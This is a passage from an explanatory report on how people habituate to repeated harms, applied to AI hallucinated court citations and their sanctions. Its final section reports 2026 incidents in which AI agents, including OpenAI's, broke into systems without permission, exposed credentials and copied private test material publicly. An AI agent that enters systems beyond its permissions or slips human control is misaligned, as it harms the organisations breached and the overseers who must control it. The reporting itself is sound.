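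An observer sees only the combined result of habituation and sensitization. As *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* summarises the theory, sensitization, when it occurs, prevails early in the series and habituation takes over later. Suppose the direct response starts at 10 and loses a fifth of its strength with each repetition, giving 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. A gentle stimulus adds no arousal, so the observer sees this steady decline. A harsh one might add arousal of 0, 4, 5, 3 and 1, for totals of 10, 12, 11.4, 8.1 and 5.1. An experimenter using the harsh stimulus would report sensitization if the experiment stopped after the second stimulus, but habituation if it stopped after the fifth.

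Whether repetition dulls or sharpens a reaction can also depend on what the experimenter measures. The startle reflex is the jump that follows a sudden loud sound. According to *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment as a Hallmark*, habituation mainly determines how large the jump is, and sensitization mainly determines how quickly it comes. Louder sounds favour sensitization.

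Psychologists have not settled on one theory of habituation. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* lists the dual-process theory as one of three that have dominated the field. Another, comparator theory, is closer to the idea of a baseline. In this theory, the brain stores a model of what it has been sensing and responds to whatever differs from it.

### What speeds up habituation and what undoes it

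Psychologists agree much more about when habituation occurs than about why. They drew up a list of its main features in the 1960s, and specialists who reviewed the list forty years later largely confirmed it. *Learning in Plants* gives a version of it:

- **Intensity:** animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones.
- **Spacing:** they habituate faster when the stimuli follow each other quickly.
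- **Variety:** once they have habituated to one stimulus, they also respond less to similar ones.
- **Pauses:** the response recovers if the stimulus stays away for a long time, but it fades faster each time the series starts again.
- **Interruption:** a strong new stimulus brings back the response to the old one, though this effect also wears off if the new stimulus keeps recurring.

Several of these features make sense if habituation saves effort. *Human cold habituation* suggests that people and animals conserve energy by responding less to a repeated stressor that does not threaten their lives, while still responding to unfamiliar stressors.

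If the same rules held for public reactions, people would lose interest fastest in harms that are mild, frequent and similar. A long quiet spell or one shocking case would temporarily revive their interest. The moral repetition effect fits the rule about spacing, since it was weaker when people saw headlines over several days than in laboratory sessions. But the laboratory experiments differed in other ways too, and a news story, which readers can compare with the last one, is a very different stimulus from a tap on the skin. The rules for reflexes therefore offer only reasonable guesses about public reactions.

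### Anxious tweets and the Covid-19 death toll

The pandemic is a hard test of the claim that people react less to a repeated threat, because it was severe and new. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, examined 1,465 American tweets from January to early December 2020 that each shared a news article about the pandemic. The researchers drew about 32 tweets a week at random from a pool of 1.4 million and left out retweets to capture people's own reactions to the news they shared.

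A word-counting program, LIWC, measured the percentage of anxious words, such as "worried" and "risk", in each article and tweet. The researchers then sorted the tweets into four bands by how many Americans had died of Covid-19 by the day of the tweet. Because many tweets contained no anxious words, the researchers separately analysed whether a tweet contained any and, if it did, what percentage of its words were anxious.

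Tweets became less anxious as the death toll rose. Among tweets sharing articles without anxious words, the model's estimates imply that about 10 per cent contained an anxious word while the toll was below 22,253, and about 4 per cent did once it had passed 133,665. People also shared articles with fewer anxious words as the toll rose. While the toll was below 22,253, each additional percentage point of anxious words in an article multiplied the odds of an anxious tweet by 2.65.

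Stevens and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that news articles had seemingly lost their ability to make readers anxious. If articles had lost this ability, the link between an anxious article and an anxious tweet should have weakened as deaths rose. The researchers tested for this in the three higher death bands in each of two analyses, and none of the six results was statistically significant. The estimated link was consistently weaker only in the analysis of how anxious the tweets were. In the analysis of whether a tweet contained any anxious words, it was stronger in the two highest bands.

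The death toll is also a poor measure of the threat at a given moment. A running total can only rise, so it mostly tracks the passage of time, and anything else that changed during 2020 could account for the calmer tweets. By September people knew more about who was at risk and how to protect themselves, so the change could reflect adaptation as much as habituation. The study also did not track the same people over time, so the anxious ones may have stopped posting. Stevens and colleagues offered desensitization as an explanation for why many Americans ignored health advice, but they did not measure anyone's behaviour.

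They did cite two similar findings. As violence rose in part of Mexico, people there expressed fewer negative emotions on Twitter, and tweets about mass shootings in the United States came to contain fewer negative words over three years. They also pointed out that becoming less anxious can help people carry on with everyday tasks in difficult circumstances.

Heavy exposure to news of a harm can also go together with strong anxiety. *Exposure to the COVID-19 news on social media and consequent psychological distress* describes a 2020 telephone survey of 1,563 adults in Iran. Those with more exposure to pandemic news on social media had about twice the odds of being anxious and about twice the odds of having changed their health behaviour. Respondents answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the news made people anxious or anxious people sought out the news.

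### Spotting more when there is less to spot

When a harm becomes rarer, people may start counting milder things as instances of it. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven experiments with Harvard students.

In the first study, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, in shades from very purple to very blue. They pressed one key if the dot was blue and another if it was not. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students the proportion then fell in steps to 6 per cent, while for the others it stayed at half. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgements hardly changed.

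The researchers then varied the conditions and the material, always comparing the students with a group for whom the proportions stayed the same.

| What the students judged | Students | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue fell from 50% to 6% | More in-between dots called blue |
| Dots, after a warning that blue would become rarer | 39 | Same fall | Same effect |
| Dots, with some students told to be consistent | 91 | Same fall | Same effect |
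| Dots, with a gradual or a sudden fall | 37 | Same fall | Same effect, whether gradual or sudden |
| Dots | 22 | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer in-between dots called blue |
| Computer-generated faces | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More in-between faces called threatening |
| Proposals for scientific studies | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to 4.1% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

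In the third experiment, Levari and colleagues also offered some students a chance to win $10 for being among the most consistent. The prize reduced the effect by roughly 30 per cent on the researchers' statistical measure, while the instruction alone did not reduce it.

The experiment with proposals comes closest to testing moral judgement. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposed studies based on short descriptions. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. As the plainly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

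The effect appeared in cases near the boundary, and students did not start calling the purplest dots blue. Because students only sorted items into two categories, the experiments measured where people draw the line, not how strongly they feel about what lies beyond it.

### Why a borderline case looks worse

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most extreme items they have seen, and partly by how many of those items are milder. In outline:

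apparent severity = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items that are milder)

Suppose an ethics board scores proposals from 0 (harmless) to 10 (outrageous), and w is one half. A proposal that scores 5 is in the middle of the range. If half the proposals are milder, its apparent severity is 0.5. If bad proposals become so rare that 94 per cent of proposals are milder, the same proposal's apparent severity rises to 0.72. If they become so common that only 6 per cent are milder, it falls to 0.28.

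The theory also predicts that the effect should shrink when the range of cases is wider. If the few remaining bad proposals include some with a score of 20, the same proposal lies only a quarter of the way along the range, and its apparent severity is about 0.60 instead of 0.72. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites later work by Levari which found that extending the range reduced or eliminated the effect. A few extreme cases may therefore keep people from widening a category even as typical cases become rare.

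Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, describes experiments by Sean Devine and others in which showing women a disproportionate number of thin bodies changed what they judged to be a normal weight. However, according to Albrecht and Spektor, the effect appears in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's, and the theory can't explain this difference. If the effect depended only on the range and frequency of what people had just seen, it should appear in both. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that what people have already learned from their culture may limit how far a few hundred pictures can change what they judge to be normal.

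### Alarm after improvement, calm during decline

Suppose an inspector reads 50 reports of serious failings and 150 of doubtful ones each month. At first she records all the serious failings and a tenth of the doubtful ones, 65 in all. A few years later she reads only five reports of serious failings a month, but still 150 of doubtful ones. If she now records all the serious failings and half of the doubtful ones, her total rises to 80, even though serious failings have fallen by 90 per cent.

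If serious failings later rise from five to 50 and she returns to her old boundary, her total will fall from 80 to 65. Anyone who relies on her totals will worry more when things improve and less when they get worse. These numbers are invented, and a total would move in the wrong direction only if there were many doubtful cases and her boundary moved a long way. With fewer doubtful cases, it would move in the right direction but understate the change.

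Levari and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when conditions improve. They suggested that people who work to reduce a problem may not notice their success, because they judge each new case against the better conditions they have created. They also suggested that this may be one reason most people think the world is getting worse despite great progress against poverty and infant mortality.

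There is much less evidence about what happens when harms become more common. Only one experiment, with 22 students judging dots, increased the proportion of blue ones. No participants saw threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common, so the prediction that people would tolerate more borderline wrongs as serious ones multiplied is an extrapolation. It agrees with research on what people consider normal, which finds that a worsening average lowers the standard. But serious harms also differ from blue dots because each new case can hurt someone, and the victims have reasons to object that don't depend on how rare the harm is.

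Whether a concept's boundary should move depends on what people use the concept for. Levari and colleagues contrasted a shopper, who can sensibly accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, with a police officer, who should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Public debate about a harm often involves both kinds of concept. A safety authority may have good reason to pursue smaller faults after it has dealt with the large ones, as long as it does not compare its new count with the old one.

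### What happens when people learn whether they were right

Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress (2018) that knowing about the problem was not enough to prevent it and that no one yet knew what would. Later experiments suggested part of an answer. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) addressed two conflicting findings. In earlier research on tasks such as searching luggage for weapons, people missed more targets when targets were rare. In one simulated baggage check, misses increased considerably when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50 to 2 per cent. The students in Levari's experiments had instead counted more things as targets when targets became rare.

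Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They recruited 60 people online, analysed the answers of 51, and had each person judge the colour of 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In both rounds the share of blue dots fell suddenly from 50 to 10 per cent. Once blue dots were rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in Levari's experiments, and fewer with it.

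The researchers suggest that people can track both their answers and their mistakes. Without feedback, someone knows only how often she has answered "blue", and if she notices that she rarely does, she may become readier to say it. With feedback, she also learns about her mistakes. When blue dots are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so she becomes more cautious about saying it. Feedback had the same effect in a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes. People who began with feedback did not widen the category even after the feedback stopped.

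Feedback can therefore replace a tendency to see too many cases with a tendency to miss them. For example, a guard who checks every alarm and nearly always finds nothing may come to dismiss a real one. A newspaper reader who decides that a company's conduct is a scandal rarely finds out whether she was right, so the experiments without feedback are probably the better guide to public opinion.

Lyu and colleagues' results also confirm the original finding for dots, though not independently, since Levari worked on both studies. A researcher is seeking collaborators to replicate the 2018 experiments through *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on FORRT, a website that promotes replicating published research. The effect is well supported for colours and simple shapes, but the finding about ethics, which matters more for recurring harms, still rests largely on 84 students.

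### Concept creep over decades

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a much slower change, which he called concept creep. He argued that psychologists and the public had broadened several concepts of harm over recent decades, namely abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. The concepts had spread to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" came to cover online messages, and to milder ones, as when "trauma" came to cover events that threaten nobody's life. Levari and colleagues give the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion, but which can now include making too little eye contact.

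Concept creep may partly be a long-run version of what happened in the experiments with dots and proposals. As violence and open cruelty become less common, milder behaviour may stand out more, so that people start to use the old words for it. Nobody has shown how much of the historical change came from such a decline. The students in the experiments moved their boundaries within a single session, without talking to one another, whereas campaigners, courts and doctors argue openly over what counts as abuse. A concept can also expand while the original harm is as common as ever, because people have started listening to victims or researchers have learned that milder forms do damage.

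Critics object that the word "creep" makes a considered change sound like an accident. They argue that a broader concept may correct an earlier failure to notice harm. The older concept of rape that excluded forced sex within marriage, for example, was not more precise. Others reply that when a word covers everything from insults to torture, people can no longer tell from it how serious a case is. Levari and colleagues noted that some people see these expansions as political correctness and others see them as a social awakening, and they declined to take sides.

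Haslam's critics have also objected that his examples came mainly from the concerns of the political left. Later research found that people on the right tend to use broad definitions of some of their own central concepts, such as sexual deviance. This makes it less likely that concept creep is limited to one political outlook, but it does not show whether any particular expansion is justified.

Concept creep, in which the concept of a harm widens, can make the harm seem to have grown when it hasn't. A baseline that has shifted downwards has the opposite effect, hiding real growth. Both can affect the same harm at once. For example, a count of bullying might rise because schools record more kinds of behaviour, even as teachers grow used to the insults they hear every day.

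### An accident as a sign of worse to come

The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that some accidents cause alarm out of proportion to their damage because people treat them partly as information about what may follow. He called this an accident's signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, he argued, because people think they understand railways, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal because people take it as a warning of further, possibly catastrophic accidents.

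He based this on surveys in which people rated how far an accident with a given technology would serve as a warning to society. Ratings were highest for technologies people dreaded and felt they did not understand. The surveys covered single accidents, many of them imaginary, so they do not show how people react to repeated ones.

This kind of alarm can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose people start with a rough idea of how often a technology fails, worth as much as having seen a accidents in b years. After n more accidents in t more years, a standard way of updating their estimate is:

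estimated accidents per year = (a + n) / (b + t)

For a familiar railway, let a be 50 and b be 100, which gives an estimate of 0.50 serious accidents a year. One accident in the following year raises the estimate to 0.505, an increase of 1 per cent. For a new technology, let a be 1 and b be 20. One accident in the first year raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.095, nearly doubling it.

If the new technology then has one accident every year, the second raises the estimated accident rate by 43 per cent and the tenth by only 6 per cent. Each accident is less surprising than the last, but after ten the estimate has risen more than sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.37 a year. A reader who no longer finds the accidents newsworthy could therefore be more worried about the technology than she was at the start. The falling signal value justifies commenting less on each accident, but it isn't a reason to think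 the danger has passed.

Signal value can also recover. If the eleventh accident happens in a way that nobody thought possible, it casts doubt on the whole estimate of the risk. Habituation researchers would also expect a revived reaction, because a strong new stimulus restores a faded response. But they would expect that reaction to fade again with time, whereas a changed estimate should last until people have evidence that the cause is gone.

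### Conditions that favour fading or alarm

In the table, "measured" means that researchers have compared the conditions directly, often using material much simpler than a real public harm. The effect of having someone to blame is the least certain. People stop commenting on unusual weather, for which nobody is responsible, but they also judge corporate wrongdoing slightly less harshly when they read about it again.

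| Condition | Likely effect on the reaction | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual or sudden change | People are often said to overlook gradual change, but they widened a category equally after a gradual and a sudden fall in cases | Measured for coloured dots; inferred for harms that grow worse |
| Same or varied events | Reactions fade faster to similar events, and a strong new one revives them | Measured for simple responses; inferred for news and public opinion |
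| Ownerless or with someone to blame | Blame may keep anger alive, especially if the same party fails again | Inferred |
| Mild or severe | Reactions to mild events fade sooner, while severe ones can sharpen them at first | Measured for simple responses; inferred for public harms |
| Understood or unfamiliar technology | An accident alarms people more when they do not understand the technology | Measured in ratings of single accidents; inferred for a series |

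## Routine AI errors: invented court citations and other everyday failures

Court filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot are one of the few recurring AI failures that researchers can count, because judges write decisions about them. The incidents are mild, frequent and similar, so people should lose interest in them quickly. But someone is responsible for every filing and has usually had plenty of warning, so judges also have reason to become harsher.

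Invented court citations are what researchers call hallucinations, plausible but false statements produced by a language model. Legal citations follow a standard format, so a model can easily imitate one. No lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to look up a citation to tell whether it is real.

### The first famous case

In 2023 two lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research. "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases," he told the judge, according to Fortune (2023). When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and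 their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his own opinion as an example, and the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first published its text with working links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Three years later, both databases attach a standard warning to decisions that discuss invented citations, and Westlaw has added "Use of artificial intelligence" to its century-old index of legal topics.

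Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this naive.

### From eleven cases to more than a thousand

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used record, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning, so the total number of entries is not the number of punishments.

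The yearly figures below come from three counts of his database, made at different dates. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) covers the world, and Pamela Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) covers the United States. The third count, by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, covers American cases involving a lawyer.

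| Year | Worldwide | United States | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 53 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 622 (to mid-December) | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | No yearly figure | 668 (to 27 July) | 361 (to 12 October) |

By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases from all years, 1,492 of them American. In about 60 per cent of the American cases, people representing themselves had filed the document.

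Other counts confirm the scale. In early June 2026, when Charlotin listed about 720 decisions by American federal courts, Lexis had put its warning on 673 and Westlaw on 645. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that a separate database, run by Courtready, recorded 8 decisions in Canada in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October.

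These counts cannot show whether AI tools have become more error-prone or their users more careless. Far more people used chatbots for legal work in 2026 than in 2023, and nobody knows how many filings chatbots helped to write. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That would be true if Charlotin had merely become better at finding decisions. But if nobody checked a fake citation in 2023, no judge wrote a decision about it, so he cannot find one now.

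The growth seems to have stopped in 2026. Andrea Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters. Charlotin's totals are compatible with a plateau, since he was adding five or six cases a day in December 2025 and his database grew by about five a day between then and October 2026. However, the Canadian count kept rising, and recent decisions can take months to reach any database.

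A fall in Charlotin's count of fake citation cases would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that lawyers had started to check their citations, which would be adaptation. But his database includes only cases in which a judge thought the matter worth discussing, so the count also depends on how remarkable judges find it. If judges grew tired of the subject and ignored fake citations, the count would fall even if lawyers filed as many as before.

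The tools show little sign of having solved the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others which found that specialised legal research products hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates are not falling consistently from one GPT model to the next.

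### When would a thousand cases a year seem normal?

The moving average that Moore and colleagues estimated for temperature can illustrate how such counts might come to seem ordinary. Nobody has measured how long people take to get used to AI failures, and the window of two to eight years earlier comes from Americans' comments on cold weather. For simplicity, all seven years get the same weight. Dividing a count by its baseline makes more sense than subtracting the baseline, since 20 extra cases mean more after a year with ten than after a year with a thousand.

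If a count doubles every year, the count two years ago was a quarter of today's, and the count eight years ago was 1/256 of it. Therefore:

this year's count ÷ baseline = 7 ÷ (1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/256) ≈ 14

The ratio stays at about 14 for as long as the doubling continues, so the count never comes to seem normal. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 American cases for 2026. If the number reached 1,200 and stayed there, it could come to seem normal.

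| Year | Cases that year | Baseline | Cases ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,200 | 7 | 175 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 253 | 4.7 |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 596 | 2.0 |
| 2032 | 1,200 | 937 | 1.3 |
| 2034 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.0 |

By 2034 the yearly number of cases would seem entirely normal, although courts would have dealt with more than 11,000 since 2023. Most of the adjustment would happen by 2030.

The result depends heavily on how many past years the baseline includes. Someone who compares each year only with the one before would see a count that doubles every year as just twice the baseline, and a count that levels off as normal after one year. A court clerk who handles invented citations every week may adjust even faster.

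### What the courts did

American judges still require whoever signs a filing to make sure its citations are real, and they have become less willing to accept excuses. In 2023 Schwartz could plausibly say that he had not known ChatGPT invented cases. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer before him had learned of fabricated quotations in a draft, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The same month, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite exist.

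The heaviest penalties now far exceed those in the Mata case. In a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' side cited two nonexistent cases, then seven more, then another six. The court ordered two lawyers to pay over $100,000 and dismissed the plaintiffs' suit, according to Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties*. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief were invented. The lawyer's response to the judge's demand for an explanation contained another false citation, and a reply he later proposed contained one more. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered him in October to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, as National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts.

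In these cases, judges were punishing repetition by the same person. This supports the suggestion that people react more strongly to a repeated offence when there is an identifiable culprit, though legal rules may explain the harsher penalties better than anger does. The New York judge had to find bad faith before she could impose sanctions on her own initiative, and bad faith is easier to find in someone who carries on after a warning. Honesty can lead to a lighter penalty. When the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

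Typical penalties have not risen in the same way. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 in cases involving American lawyers where a sum was recorded, which is less than the fine in Mata. Edwards fined the Louisiana lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Courts appear to be punishing a smaller share of cases, judging by Langham's own figures, although she writes of an "ongoing crackdown" with fewer warnings. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (about 19 per cent) and in 58 of 668 in 2026, up to 27 July (about 9 per cent). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11 to 3 per cent. The decline cannot be due to a larger share of people without lawyers, whom judges tend to spare, because the share of cases in which lawyers were responsible barely changed, from 40 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026.

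Delay may explain part of the fall, since a court may issue a warning or demand an explanation months before it imposes a fine. But the number of fines for early 2026 would have to more than double to match the previous year's rate. Judges with crowded dockets may also be settling for warnings because sanctions proceedings would take more time. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a Texas judge who said her court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

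Courts have kept the standard and now expect lawyers to know more, but they apparently enforce the standard less often. This differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where engineers wrote a permitted amount of erosion into their criteria. None of these judges has suggested that one or two invented cases per brief would be tolerable. Each published sanction also works against normalization by making it harder for the next lawyer to plead ignorance. By June 2026, other courts had cited the Mata decision 289 times, according to Lexis.

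Judges now expect invented citations but do not find them acceptable. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* (2026) describes an appellate judge's list of lawyers' misconduct, which includes both "citing A.I.-hallucinated cases" and asking to suspend a murder trial for an Ernest Hemingway look-alike contest. This fits Effron's finding that repetition did not soften judgements when people relied on reason. Lower penalties could still weaken the standard over time if lawyers come to see a warning as a tolerable risk.

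### What the press did

Press coverage of the average case seems to have fallen steeply. The AI Incident Database, which groups press reports by event, lists 58 reports on *Mata*. It lists 26 on a brief filed in February 2025 by lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, and 11 on a filing against Walmart the same month. It has four on the Fifth Circuit's fine in February 2026. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, a harsher penalty than the one in *Mata*, but the database has only one report on the suspension.

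This measure is rough because older incidents have had longer to collect reports, Lindell was already famous, and the editors don't try to gather every article. According to Daniel Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May through July 2026, they added only 148 incidents of all kinds in those months. The measure also compares coverage per case, and total coverage may well have grown. A thousand cases with one report each would produce far more articles than Mata did.

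A new case now seems to stand out only if something about it is unusual. In 2026 the OECD's incident monitor carried items headed *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing*, about one of New York's most prestigious law firms, and *US Judge Rebukes DOJ for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citation*, about the Department of Justice. According to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo (2026), The Guardian reported in November that there had been at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year. In one, a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's personal statement, and in another, an acting senior prosecutor cited a fictitious precedent.

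Journalists also report the running total, which keeps the subject in the news after single cases have lost their novelty. There might be no total without Charlotin, who was tiring of the work by the end of 2025. "It's really starting to feel a bit too much," he told Bloomberg Law.

Press attention and judicial response therefore diverged. Reporters need a reason to write about yet another invented citation, but a judge who finds one in a brief has to decide what to do about it. Coverage of individual cases could give the impression that the problem faded between 2023 and 2026, even though courts were seeing far more of it.

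Driverless cars show how much attention a less familiar failure can attract. In October 2025 a robot taxi killed Kit Kat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. The New York Times put the story on its front page and later published a second article. Its reporter remarked that human drivers had killed several cats in the preceding weeks without such coverage. This fits Slovic's idea that accidents with unfamiliar technology cause more alarm, but nobody appears to have measured whether reactions fade as robot taxi collisions recur.

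### When getting used to failures is reasonable

The psychologist Paul Bloom uses the cat to argue that people often react too strongly to AI failures. In *Death by AI*, he says journalists and scientists ask whether an AI system ever kills someone or gives bad medical advice, when they should ask how it compares with the alternative. A car buyer compares a Honda Civic's safety record with those of other cars, rather than asking whether anyone has ever died in one.

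Bloom blames two errors of reasoning. People give vivid cases too much weight, and they compare a new technology with perfection while overlooking the faults of the one they already have. To counter the second error, he imagines a city whose taxis have always driven themselves. If switching to human drivers would kill five more people a year, its residents would demand a very good reason for the switch. He thinks the data suggest that driverless cars are safer, but his argument about comparison does not depend on that.

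On this view, a person who becomes calmer about robot taxi collisions may have learned that they are rarer than collisions with human drivers. This differs from a shifting baseline, where the person is calm because this year's collisions resemble last year's. Bloom compares robot taxis with the record of human drivers, which does not depend on how common AI failures have become.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of this calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense, so the word does not mean harmless or minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs,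 and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society can deal with most AI failures through familiar institutions such as professional duties, courts and safety rules. Invented citations fit this view fairly well, because judges applied duties that lawyers already had. But Bear and Knobe found that "normal" also suggests how things ought to be, so readers may take the word as a reason to accept failures, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not intend.

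Bloom's comparison is hard to make for court filings. Lawyers also made citation errors before chatbots, though usually through haste or misunderstanding. Without AI, people who cannot afford a lawyer might file a worse document or none. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, observed that these people's filings had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts must check one by one. Charlotin likewise thinks AI has improved access to justice. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, which is the number needed to judge whether the gain outweighs the harm.

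The comparison is easier for lawyers, because they can use AI and then look up the cases. Bloom's argument might excuse an occasional error that remains after a reasonable check, but not skipping the check, since checking takes little effort.

### Low rates, large totals and shared causes

The number of errors can grow even when the error rate is low and falling. Suppose one in a thousand AI-assisted filings contains an invented case. With 100,000 such filings a year, courts receive 100 of them. If the rate then halves but the number of filings rises to two million, courts receive 1,000, and judges have ten times as many to deal with. Bloom could fairly reply that the benefits have grown too, and that people should compare both totals with those of the alternative. But the benefits go largely to those who file the documents, and the number of judges has not grown twentyfold, as the number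 of filings has.

OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of chatbot messages, or 500,000 in every billion, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure measures how often users show distress, and the share of bad replies would be smaller. In an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) raises the related objection that treating harmful replies as measurable deviations makes them look like rare errors, when the danger may come from building systems that simulate care and keep users engaged.

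Failures can also share a cause, which an average rate doesn't show. Human drivers make mostly separate mistakes, but every driverless taxi in a fleet may run the same software, so a single bad update could affect them all on the same day. A good record last year is therefore weaker evidence of future safety for such a fleet than for the same number of human drivers.

Courts have a similar weakness because they rely on several people to check the same citation. Opposing lawyers catch many of the fakes, and judges catch others. These checks work best when they are independent, but in June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned four lawyers from both sides of a contract dispute for filing AI-generated citations, according to OECD's *Mississippi Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026). Langham's 2026 figures also include four cases in which judges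 were responsible for the false material.

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the known incidents are a tiny share of American litigation, but argues that the real danger is undetected fakes, because later decisions may rely on them. The best-known fake has not caused this problem so far. Only one other court has cited the invented opinion that Castel attached to his ruling, and it did so when disciplining a lawyer for hallucinated citations. This is reassuring, but because that opinion was already identified as fake, it is little guide to what happens with fakes that nobody has noticed.

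## Whether the agent break-ins of 2026 became background noise

Starting in July 2026, reports emerged of AI agents entering computer systems they had no permission to use. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. Few people were used to such incidents, whereas judges see so many invented citations that they have come to expect them. But the reports came so quickly that by the autumn some people who follow AI closely said the incidents had stopped surprising them.

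The polls do not show that the wider public grew used to the incidents. Concern about AI stayed high through September and early October. But most of the increase that pollsters documented came before July, so the incidents may have changed public opinion very little.

### From Hugging Face to an Australian health portal

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the break-in exposed a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and that some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI said the break-in had not affected customer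 data or interrupted the service. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), published on 23 July, described the event as something "once seen only in science fiction" and reported that some people saw it as a "warning shot".

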